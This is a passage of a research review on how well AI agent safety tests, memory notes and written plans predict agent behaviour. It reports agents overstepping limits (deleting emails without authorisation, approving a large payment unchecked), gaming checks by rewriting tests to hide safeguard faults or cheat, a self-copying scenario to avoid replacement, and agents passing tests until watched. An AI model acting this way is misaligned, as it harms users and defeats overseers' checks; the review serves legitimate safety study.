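After adjusting for models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no significant association between three safety scores and success on 40 customer-service tasks for a shop. But their study had an 80% chance of detecting an association only if the correlation was about 0.62 or stronger. For AgentHarm, the interval ran from −0.79 to +0.23. They conclude that meaningful associations remain possible.

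### Whether the test measures what it is named after

A test has construct validity when it measures the property it is named after. If it measures something else, a larger sample doesn't help. Psychologists expect people who score as extraverts on a questionnaire to behave like extraverts outside it, and an agent's score on a safety test should likewise be evidence of how safely it behaves outside the test.

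Even the formula for a score can undermine this. R-Judge's headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that it flags). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, which is 0.527. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.690

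Wang and colleagues found that a program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones solves the problem, because the program then scores only 0.5.

Validity is hardest to establish for claims about what a model knows or aims at. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full range, and produced results that would hold in real use. None of the 19 rated highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Tests of self-knowledge were particularly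 weak because a model may have memorised the right answers. For example, a model that correctly identifies itself as an AI assistant could be repeating a sentence from its training. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025 and assesses the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a broader argument against a common kind of safety assessment, in which researchers give a bare model a short description of a situation and ask what it would do or what would be right. In one example from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model is looking after a child and chooses between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that inferring from a good score that agents built on the model are safe requires assuming both that the model's answers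 carry over to its behaviour in a scaffold and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.

The paper focuses on the first assumption, using the example of an AI system about to be retired. In a questionnaire, the model reads that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. An agent in the same position might receive a long stream of lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office chat and an email that mentions the update in passing. It would have to work out that the email mattered, and copying itself would not be listed as an option. It could also act over many steps and respond to the results, while its scaffold supplied memory and encouraged planning. So the agent's inputs, possible actions, interactions and internal processing all differ from those of the bare model.

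The example makes it plausible that a model's answers don't match its behaviour, but the evidence is uneven. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a simple scaffold that raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This is strong evidence that scaffolds change what a model can do, but weaker evidence that they change what it is inclined to do. They also cite more direct evidence from experiments in which models carried out harmful tasks as agents after refusing them in chat. They accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

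A questionnaire could still be useful if models can predict their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 models and nine behavioural evaluations. They measured how often each model did something under various conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back, and asked the model to predict those rates. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of just +0.04 with their behaviour. When they saw the exact test items, the correlation rose to +0.24. But when models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" using the same items, their answers predicted their own behaviour about as well, at +0.28. Models seem to have some idea of how AI assistants behave but little special knowledge of themselves.

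*AgentHabit* (2026) found a similar gap in everyday agent tasks. Openly admitting mistakes was the most common self-description for all 14 models tested, with one tie, but it was the most common observed behaviour for only one model.

The best reply to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young is *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), though it was not written as one. It argues that earlier studies asked about the wrong things, since broad personality traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people. Kocielnik and colleagues instead asked 11 models about the specific behaviour to be tested, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was +0.40, within the range found in people.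 It was highest for honesty (+0.67) and lower for the card game (+0.22). Broad traits predicted almost nothing. The +0.40 average excludes a test of implicit bias, in which models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

This is a good argument for narrow questions, but not for general safety scores. In a shared conversation, the model may act consistently with its earlier answers because it can see them. In separate conversations, which are closer to real use, the relationship held for some behaviours but broke down for others, including going along with what other people say.

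Slama and colleagues did use separate queries, and all five of their models gave donation advice that closely matched their stated preferences. But recommending a charity is similar to stating a preference for one. They found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex agent tasks. The evidence that a model's answers predict its behaviour is therefore weakest for the kind of system that concerns Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young.

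Their proposed remedy would work for any of the tests in this area. Researchers train some models to show a dangerous behaviour reliably, put them in various scaffolds and situations, and see whether the assessment catches them. If it does not, a clean result for another model is weak evidence that the model is safe. The invented deletion test, for example, would include a model trained never to ask for approval. It should also pass models that are known to ask, since a test that fails every agent would catch the dangerous ones too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note as a remaining limitation that a model trained to misbehave openly may be much easier to catch than one that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over.

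## Does an agent's written memory govern what it does?

Two 2026 studies count, in opposite ways, against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's first prediction, that stored text governs behaviour. In one, researchers replaced agents' stored lessons with meaningless symbols, and the agents did about as well as before. In the other, a note from a routine file deletion led an agent to put through a $1.2 million payment run without checking where the money was going.

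### Damaging what an agent has learned

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store experience from past tasks and reuse it while the model's weights stay fixed. This experience can be raw, meaning a step-by-step record of what an agent saw and did in a successful attempt, or condensed, meaning a short lesson that a model draws from such records. In a question-answering task, for instance, a raw record lists the Wikipedia searches that led to a correct answer, and one condensed lesson is to look up a person's exact name to avoid confusing people with similar names.

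The study covers four frameworks. ExpeL collects its experience in advance and gives the model both records and lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet also uses both, but updates its store as it works. ReasoningBank updates its store too, but keeps only lessons. G-Memory serves a team of agents and combines lessons with two sets of records, one that people selected beforehand and one that the team builds up. Zhao and colleagues used 13 models and nine environments, including question answering, mathematics, web tasks and ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text.

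They then damaged the stored text in several ways and measured how often the agents still succeeded:

| Intervention | Applied to | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Records and lessons | The heading that introduces the experience, with nothing under it |
| Shuffle | Records | The same steps in random order |
| Irrelevant | Records and lessons | A record of an unrelated task, or a remark such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
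| Corrupt | Lessons | The lesson with error tags in place of some words |
| Filler | Lessons | Strings of dots, asterisks and hash signs |

In separate runs, they removed the records or the lessons altogether, including the heading.

Damaging the raw records usually lowered performance. With the model Qwen3-235B, a G-Memory team completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, but only 47.8% when irrelevant records replaced the selected ones. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own records lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. Damaging the lessons usually made little difference. The Qwen3-235B team still completed 77.6% of the tasks when filler replaced its lessons. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, an ExpeL agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with its lessons intact and between 47% and 56% with them damaged in various ways.

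Zhao and colleagues ran six Qwen3 models of different sizes in ExpeL, where each model writes its own lessons. The larger models succeeded more often, but the content of the lessons had about equally little effect on the behavior of all six.

The raw records might have overshadowed the lessons. ReasoningBank helps test this explanation because its agents have only lessons. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons from an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate fell on all four groups of web tasks they tested. But when they replaced the lessons with irrelevant remarks or symbols, the success rate hardly changed and sometimes rose slightly. The agent apparently benefited from having some text in that place, regardless of its content.

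### What an unchanged score can hide

Zhao and colleagues call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience significantly changes the agent's behaviour. However, they mostly report the success rate, which can stay the same even when the agent uses the experience.

The stored text may be redundant. On two further sets of questions, damaging either the lessons or the raw records made little difference. In one set, Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly with its experience intact, and between 63 and 65 with any kind of damage to the records. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model could answer from what it had learned in training. Similarly, a competent model may look up a person's exact name whether or not a stored lesson recommends it.

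Redundancy is a poor explanation of the ReasoningBank result, because removing redundant lessons should have made no difference either. The result is the study's best evidence that something other than the lessons' meaning was helping the agent.

The average success rate can also hide the effect of lessons if they help about as often as they hurt. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them, and in some of these the agent clearly acted on a lesson. In one task, the agent had to work out what refund a customer should expect for an order cancelled in 2022. With lessons, it recalled advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and it answered from the list of orders. Without them, it opened an order and gave a different figure. The model that judged the runs marked this second answer correct, although another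 example in the paper dates that order to May 2023.

Some of the interventions were also mild. In the paper's example of a corrupted lesson, the advice to look up the exact name is still readable between the error tags, so an agent that ignores the damage may be reading the lesson sensibly. Irrelevant text and filler are better tests. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two success rates near 50% is about 14 percentage points if we treat the two runs as separate samples. Using the same questions in both runs probably narrows the margin, but scores between 47% and 56% are still consistent with a moderate effect. The drop of 30 points on ALFWorld's 134 tasks is far too large to be chance.

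Zhao and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the Qwen3 models' output. The lessons had little influence at any layer, while the record of the current task dominated the later layers. This supports their interpretation, though the estimate is approximate and doesn't show which action would have changed.

A better test would swap in an equally plausible lesson that recommends a different action, but none of the paper's examples does this. The lessons are also advice on how to succeed, whereas a stored goal or a rule against deleting files tells the agent something about what its user wants, which it may have no other way of knowing. So the study is good evidence that an agent's success often does not depend on the wording of its lessons, but weak evidence that agents would ignore a stored goal or prohibition.

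### Rules that vanish while the score holds

Success rates are a particularly poor way to tell whether an agent has lost a rule. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran long tasks in the OpenCode scaffold, which compacts an agent's context by summarizing it. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The first message contains three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation.

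On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that drops out rarely returns. Rules were lost even though OpenCode's summarising prompt includes an instruction to keep constraints. Models differed greatly, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

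Yet Salle and colleagues found no measurable difference in task scores between runs with frequent compaction and runs with little for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agent can reread its files to see what it has built and what remains, but the rules exist only in the conversation. Similarly, in 44 coding sessions with real users, the next summary omitted 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of their statements about what to leave alone and 35.9% of their instructions on how to work. Models extracted and judged these constraints. The first judge estimated the overall loss at 19%, and a second estimated it at 24.5%.

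Salle and colleagues could not show that losing the rules led agents to cheat, because the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in its summary.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that such a loss changes behaviour. The study was prompted by a report that an agent had deleted emails belonging to Meta AI's director of alignment, who had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. The agent, running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reads emails from the inbox until its history exceeds 100,000 tokens. The program then summarises the history, and the user sends a message such as "continue", which does not authorise deletion.

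In 100 sessions, no agent deleted an email before compaction, but agents in 30 sessions did so afterwards. The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the instruction (37%). The comparison between behavior before and after compaction is less informative, because the user told the agent to continue only after compaction.

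Wang and colleagues then intervened by repeating the instruction in the user's first message after compaction, while keeping the summaries and inbox the same. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. This supports the prediction that stored text governs behaviour, because a single sentence prevented more than half of the violations. The prediction has limits, though, since the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions with the instruction in its context. The 100 sessions combine 20 random starts with five ways of saying "continue", so they probably provide less evidence than 100 independent observations would.

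To find out how often summaries lose such instructions, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long histories. The summarising methods they tested retained 17% of them on average, though this figure includes two simple methods that keep almost nothing. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping between 6.7% and 98% depending on the material and the summarising prompt. Retention was much higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set of agent records. Marking a constraint as important also helped, but much less.

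The proposed remedy is to store the constraints separately. A small model copies any constraint from each user message into a list, which the program adds to every summary. This retained over 90% of the constraints. On two-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%, the share of answers that complied with them rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

Keeping the original records may also be safer than rewriting them for other reasons. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems with questions about long records of agents' work. Many systems that compress the record, or retrieve parts of it by similarity, did worse than a model given the long record itself. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents free to keep, delete or merge their past episodes kept them by default and did better than agents forced to merge them into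 general lessons.

### From a clean-up to a payment run

An agent is less constrained when a summary leaves out a restriction. A note can have the same effect if it records a permission but not the circumstances in which the user gave it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens when nobody is trying to mislead the agent.

The experiment began with 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six phrases along the lines of "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and used a memory tool to write a note about the user for future sessions. Pairing each chore with each reply gave 120 sessions per model. In a typical note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions such as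 deletions, and ended with "Just proceed."

Liang and colleagues then put the note into a new session with a very different task. In 200 scenarios, half from coding and half from everyday life, the agent could find a reason to check with the user before acting. In another 100, the user was unavailable, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal a problem. A model rated the stakes of the original chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at 9. The system prompt told the agent to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

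In one scenario, the user asks the agent to apply the month's payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an outside account. Without a note, Sonnet 4.6 asked the user about the account in all ten runs. With the note from a deletion chore, it applied the settings without comment in all ten.

Across all the tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of runs without memory. With their notes, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the set of tasks. The notes came only from coding, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks. The user had asked only for fewer interruptions, but the notes also led agents to skip checks that would not have involved the user.

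The next table gives the average rates of unsafe action for five Claude models on the 200 scenarios in which the agent could ask the user. In the middle column, the agent received a transcript of the original chore instead of its own note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
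| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

### Overgeneralising in writing and in acting

An agent can make a mistake when it writes a memory or when it uses one. Liang and colleagues distinguish these errors with three sets of situations. Let *H* be the original interaction and *m* the memory that comes from it. Then sc(*H*) is the set of situations in which the learned preference or procedure is warranted, sc(*m*) is the set that the memory's wording covers, and sc_π(*m*) is the set in which the agent π acts on the memory.

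The agent overgeneralises in writing if the note covers situations that the interaction does not warrant:

sc(*m*) \ sc(*H*) ≠ ∅

An unwarranted action occurs in a situation *x* that is in sc_π(*m*) but not in sc(*H*). If *x* is in sc(*m*), the agent followed a note that was too broad. Otherwise, the note did not cover *x*, and the agent overgeneralised when it acted.

In their minimal example, acting without asking is fine in one context, *c*₀, and harmful everywhere else. The agent can write a full note, which keeps the context, or a gist, which drops it:

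*m*_full = (act, *c*₀),  *m*_gist = (act, ·)

Suppose the agent follows its note exactly. With the full note, it acts without asking only in the original context, *c*₀, and does no harm. Because the gist omits that condition, an agent with only the gist acts without asking in every context. The action is still right in *c*₀ but harmful elsewhere, so the agent's rate of harmful actions equals P(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the probability that a task comes from another context. If 90 of its next 100 tasks do, it will do harm in 90 of them.

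A transcript leaves nothing out, so sc(*m*) = sc(*H*), and any unsafe action it causes must come from overgeneralising in acting. Sonnet 4.6's rate of 33% with transcripts therefore suggests that the model extends a permission even without a badly written note. Its rate with notes is much higher, but the difference doesn't measure how much harm the writing did, because notes also differ from transcripts in length and style. For Opus 4.8, notes were no worse than transcripts.

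The effect of the kind of memory also depended on the type of task. In 47 scenarios, the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of these, whether it had notes or transcripts. In the 153 scenarios with a single item, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. Liang and colleagues do not know why batches are different.

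Keeping the original record of a permission preserves its conditions and was usually safer than keeping a note, but it did not stop agents from ignoring those conditions.

### What a reader can learn from the notes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for interpretability depends on people being able to tell what an agent will do by reading its stored beliefs and desires. Someone who reads a note learns which situations it covers, sc(*m*), but safety depends on the situations in which the agent will act on it, sc_π(*m*). Liang and colleagues compared the two.

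A model rated the scope of each instruction and of the resulting note from 0 (permission for one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission that extends to irreversible actions affecting other people). Of 599 notes, 93% were rated broader than the instruction behind them, by 2.05 levels on average. Two other models gave ratings within one level of the first model's on at least 94% of the notes, which is a fairly lenient standard for agreement on a five-level scale.

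These ratings did not consistently predict unsafe behaviour. Notes at level 2 or below led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, and notes at level 4 did so 86.0% of the time. An auditor who deleted every note above level 2 to remove the dangerous ones would have kept notes that were nearly as dangerous.

Comparing models leads to the same conclusion. All five Claude models wrote broad notes, with average increases of 1.63 to 2.28 levels, and 69% to 94% of each model's notes stated a standing rule. Yet their rates of unsafe action ranged from 5% for Fable 5 to 80% for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes, only 15% of which stated a standing rule, but they still increased unsafe actions on every set of tasks.

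Finding "Just proceed" in an agent's memory is good reason to worry, and the broadest notes were somewhat worse than the others. But a note that looks harmless provides little reassurance. Most of the notes were broad, so there may have been too few narrow ones to measure the relationship well. Level 2 is also only the middle of the scale, so an auditor who insisted on notes at level 0 might do better.

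The translation function that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described to their critics would therefore have to differ from model to model, and an auditor could not work it out from the scaffold's code. Liang and colleagues gave all the Claude models their notes in the same way, yet the models' rates of unsafe action differed by a factor of 16. Each model received its own notes, so the wording differed too, but the ratings of scope do not come close to explaining the gap.

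### Kindness, criticism and failing tests

Agents apply users' preferences about feedback too broadly, as they do permissions. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, some users told the agent about something painful, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness instead of advice. Others described a setback caused by feedback that had left errors uncorrected, and were frustrated that they had been reassured instead. The agents' notes from these conversations changed how they later judged unrelated work.

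Agents were more likely to approve of the user's mistakes after requests for kindness. Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%, and preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. After requests for rigour, agents found fault with good work. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. When the user's poem was the better of the two, it preferred that poem 24% of the time, down from 55%.

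The two kinds of note came from the same procedure and reached the agents in the same form, but they shifted the agents' judgement in opposite directions. So the agents were responding to the content of the notes, not just their presence. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' results unless the kind of text matters. The lessons in ReasoningBank and ExpeL were mostly instructions for things a model could often do anyway. These notes described what a particular user wanted, and on tasks where the model had a real choice between two courses of action, that was probably enough to change which one it chose.

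Procedures can spread the same way preferences do. Liang and colleagues gave agents a series of coding tasks in which a program was correct but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agents could not edit the program. After ten such tasks, the agents typically wrote in their notes that the program was the source of truth and that a failing test should be changed to match it.

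The agents then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the program was broken. Each program was a safeguard, such as a check on who may delete files. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem. In 11% of runs without notes and 78% of runs with notes, Sonnet 4.6 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The figures were 3% and 82% for Sonnet 5, and 5% and 41% for Opus 4.8. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users the rights of an administrator, and agents rewrote the test to require this, so the test would fail if anyone later fixed the check.

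Transcripts of the same ten tasks had almost no effect on any Claude model except Sonnet 4.6. Unlike in the batch tasks, the damage here came mainly from the agent turning its experience into a rule.

Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes from the ten repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The increases were 19 points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, so the newer model in each family was affected more. Fable 5, the strongest model, went from 18% to 19%.

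These figures count runs that reached the 300-message limit as runs without cheating, and memory affected how many runs reached it. Among the runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%, a much less reassuring result than the one for all runs. Opus 4.8's rate rose from 60% to 95%, and Opus 4.7's only from 88% to 95%. The effect on Opus 4.8 is large under both ways of counting, but the pattern across models is less certain.

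An agent can recognise that a task falls outside the scope of its notes and still go on to apply them, as Opus 4.8 did in one run. The task involved Django, a widely used web framework, and the instructions prohibited modifying the tests. The model first wrote that the task had nothing to do with the small projects in its notes, and it left the tests alone. When its submission failed, it decided that the situation matched its notes after all and edited the test.

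### How far the results reach, and what might help

Liang and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out this failure. They scripted the original conversations, simulated the high-stakes actions, and chose new tasks outside the memory's scope. The rates therefore show how strongly a note can affect an agent, not how often agents fail this way in ordinary use. Five of the six models tested come from Anthropic.

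The program automatically loaded each memory in full just before the task. An agent that has to search through hundreds of memories while handling payments might never retrieve a note about deleting a to-do file. But the set-up is realistic for some products. For example, Claude Code loads the beginning of its saved notes in every session.

Models did much of the judging. Sonnet 4.6 scored the feedback on mathematics and arguments for every model, itself included, and models rated the stakes and the scope of the notes. The results on broken safeguards don't have this weakness, because Liang and colleagues ran each edited test against the faulty program to see whether it still caught the fault. However, those results come from few notes, since there were only six series of repairs for each model and length. Opus 4.8 hid 41% of the faults after ten repairs but 18% after fifteen, so the results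 may depend heavily on which notes a model happens to write.

The study did not directly test any remedy. In the closest experiment, the memory file already contained a harmless profile of the user, with interests such as gardening. This changed the rates of unsafe action for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by at most 5 percentage points. With a longer profile, Sonnet 4.6's average rate fell from 80% to 53% because it wrote fewer standing rules, though the ones it did write were just as harmful.

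Liang and colleagues propose training models to record each permission with its task, its occasion and the person who gave it, and to treat a remembered preference as evidence rather than an instruction when the stakes are high. Better notes would address overgeneralising when the agent writes them, but would do less about agents like Sonnet 4.6, which extended permissions even when working from a complete transcript. Similarly, the list of constraints that Wang and colleagues tested keeps the user's words in the prompt but cannot make the model follow them. Liang and colleagues also propose that the program ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. If the program can recognise such actions reliably, this would work however the model interprets its notes.

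## Do agents act on the plans and reasons they write?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's second prediction, that agents act on the plans and reasons they write, could fail in several ways. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will back up a folder and then delete the old files in it. It might delete the files without making a backup. It might do both, but would have done so whatever it had written. Or its written reasoning might have led it to delete the files, but left out that a comment in one of them had suggested this. Each of these failures would mislead someone who monitors the agent by reading its plans.

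A tester can check whether an agent carries out its plan by comparing the plan with a record of the agent's actions. To check whether written reasoning causes an action, the tester has to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Influences that the agent leaves out of its reasoning are the hardest to detect, because the tester has to know about them already and usually has to plant them.

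### Plans in the system prompt

SWE-agent is an open-source scaffold for repairing software. Its system prompt contains a four-part plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and run tests to validate the patch. The program does not force the model to follow this plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 SWE-agent runs with four models under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, and six variations. Most runs were attempts at the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects.

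They sorted each agent's actions into phases and scored every run in three ways. Coverage is the share of the planned phases that occurred. Order is the share that first occurred in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean:

compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

In one run, the agent found the code, patched it and stopped, skipping half the plan. Coverage and order were both 0.5 and fidelity was 1, so compliance was ∛0.25 ≈ 0.63. Average compliance can therefore be 0.75 even if agents skip a good deal of their plans.

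| Model | Problems solved | Compliance in solved runs | Compliance in unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Devstral-small went through nearly every phase of the plan in order, but it also ran the project's existing tests, which weren't part of the plan. The other three models tended to skip reproducing the bug. GPT-5 mini did this mostly on easier problems, where the bug report probably had enough detail to locate the fault. On the hardest problems it solved, its compliance with the plan rose to 0.83. Compliance was significantly higher in solved runs only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, and the difference was small for both.

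These scores don't show whether the plan caused the behaviour, so the runs without a plan are more informative. Devstral-small still went through all four phases in most of these runs, and GPT-5 mini went through most of the phases, presumably because of their training. The two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it. All four models solved fewer problems without the plan, but the loss was minor for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and much larger for the DeepSeek models, especially R1. So Devstral-small, which had the highest compliance, was one of the models that depended least on the plan.

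Changing the plan had a similarly limited effect on the models with strong habits. When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction to reproduce the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still often reproduced it, though less consistently than with no plan. When the plan told agents to patch the code before writing the reproduction test, Devstral-small kept writing the test first. Writing the test first may well be the better way to repair software, but anyone using the plan to predict the agent's next step would have been wrong.

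### Poor plans and reminders

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan is worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation, which it normally used to catch and correct bad patches. But part of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose failures had little to do with planning. When the plan omitted reproduction, R1 wrote malformed tool calls on 349 problems, and the program eventually ended those runs. The same thing happened on 413 problems when the only difference was an extra final step asking R1 to summarize its changes. Adding that step hardly makes a plan bad, so R1 seems to have been sensitive to almost any change in this part of the prompt.

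A good plan can also make an agent do worse. Each model solved between 11 and 34 problems only without the plan. Repeated runs suggested that many of these differences were due to chance. But in the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to try to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it had seen the solution in training.

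In another setting, the program repeated the standard plan every five steps, in case the model was losing track of it as the history grew. All four models solved more problems, but most of the compliance scores barely changed. DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.83 to 0.85 in solved runs, and GPT-5 mini's stayed at 0.75. The reminders may have helped mainly by keeping agents out of unrelated folders, and a score based on broad phases would hardly reflect that. DeepSeek-R1 is again an exception. The paper describes compliance as similar for the models other than V3, yet R1's average compliance in unsolved runs is 0.42 with reminders and 0.72 under the standard plan.

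Compliance with the plan was also 13% lower on average on 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that models are less likely to have seen in training. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between searching and patching without reaching validation.

### Plans that the model writes itself

A developer wrote SWE-agent's plan, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's prediction is about plans that agents write for themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on household, web and software tasks. The model first chose a type of plan: a fixed list of steps, a list to revise along the way, a hierarchy of subgoals, or a set of alternatives to search through. It then wrote the plan, which the program put into the prompt of an ordinary agent loop. The model was still free to choose each action.

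A rule-based checker counted a plan as kept only if it could match every step that called for an action to something the agent did, in the planned order. The agent could take other actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent kept its plan.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
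| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three sets, which omits Gemma's 12.1%. The paper's text also gives different figures for WebArena. Despite these discrepancies, agents usually departed from their own plans in most of these settings.

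Agents were less likely to follow longer plans in full. In ALFWorld, they followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and about 1% or fewer of those with eight or more. Some of this decline is expected, because a single missed step counts as failure. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 85% will complete a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. But the drop in ALFWorld is too steep for this to be the whole explanation.

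The checker is strict and rather rough. It compares actions with the original plan, even when the model chose a type of plan that it was supposed to revise. Plans with alternatives are a particular problem. One plan for heating a tomato had a branch for finding it in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop. An agent needs only one branch, so completing every step would be pointless. Oota and colleagues say that these plans are not directly comparable with the others.

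Two people also judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, a kappa of 0.35 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The checker's agreement with each of them was about as weak, at 0.31 and 0.34. People evidently find it hard to say whether an agent has kept to a plan, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The low rates are still a problem for anyone who wants to use a written plan to predict each step an agent will take.

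### When the program carries out the plan

Oota and colleagues then let the program control the order of work. For a hierarchical plan, for instance, the program passed each subgoal in turn to a worker, another call to the model. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 44% of tasks with no plan, 48% with its own plan in the prompt, and 84% when the program ran every task as a hierarchy. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 38%, 36% and 44%.

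Putting the plan in the prompt added very little on these tasks, while building it into the program helped. The program also divided up the work differently, so the improvement may not come only from following the plan. The highest ALFWorld score, 92%, came from a version that tried several plans and had a judge pick the best attempt, so it had more chances to succeed. When the ordinary loop without a plan also got three attempts and a judge, it closed only part of the gap.

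When the program is in control, it makes the agent take up the steps in the planned order. The agent may not finish them, though, so a reader can't tell from the plan where the work will stop. Each run had a limit of 24 actions. Depending on the model, agents completed every step of their hierarchical plans in 30% to 41% of ALFWorld tasks and in at most 0.5% of SWE-bench tasks.

A model's ratings of an agent's plans also did little to predict whether the agent would succeed. The model rated the quality of ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the correlation between its ratings and success stayed between -0.19 and 0.19. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed having a model grade each plan for danger before the agent acts. Danger may be easier to spot than quality, but a grader that sees only the plan must still predict how the agent will carry it out.

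### Checking plans against a hidden formal model

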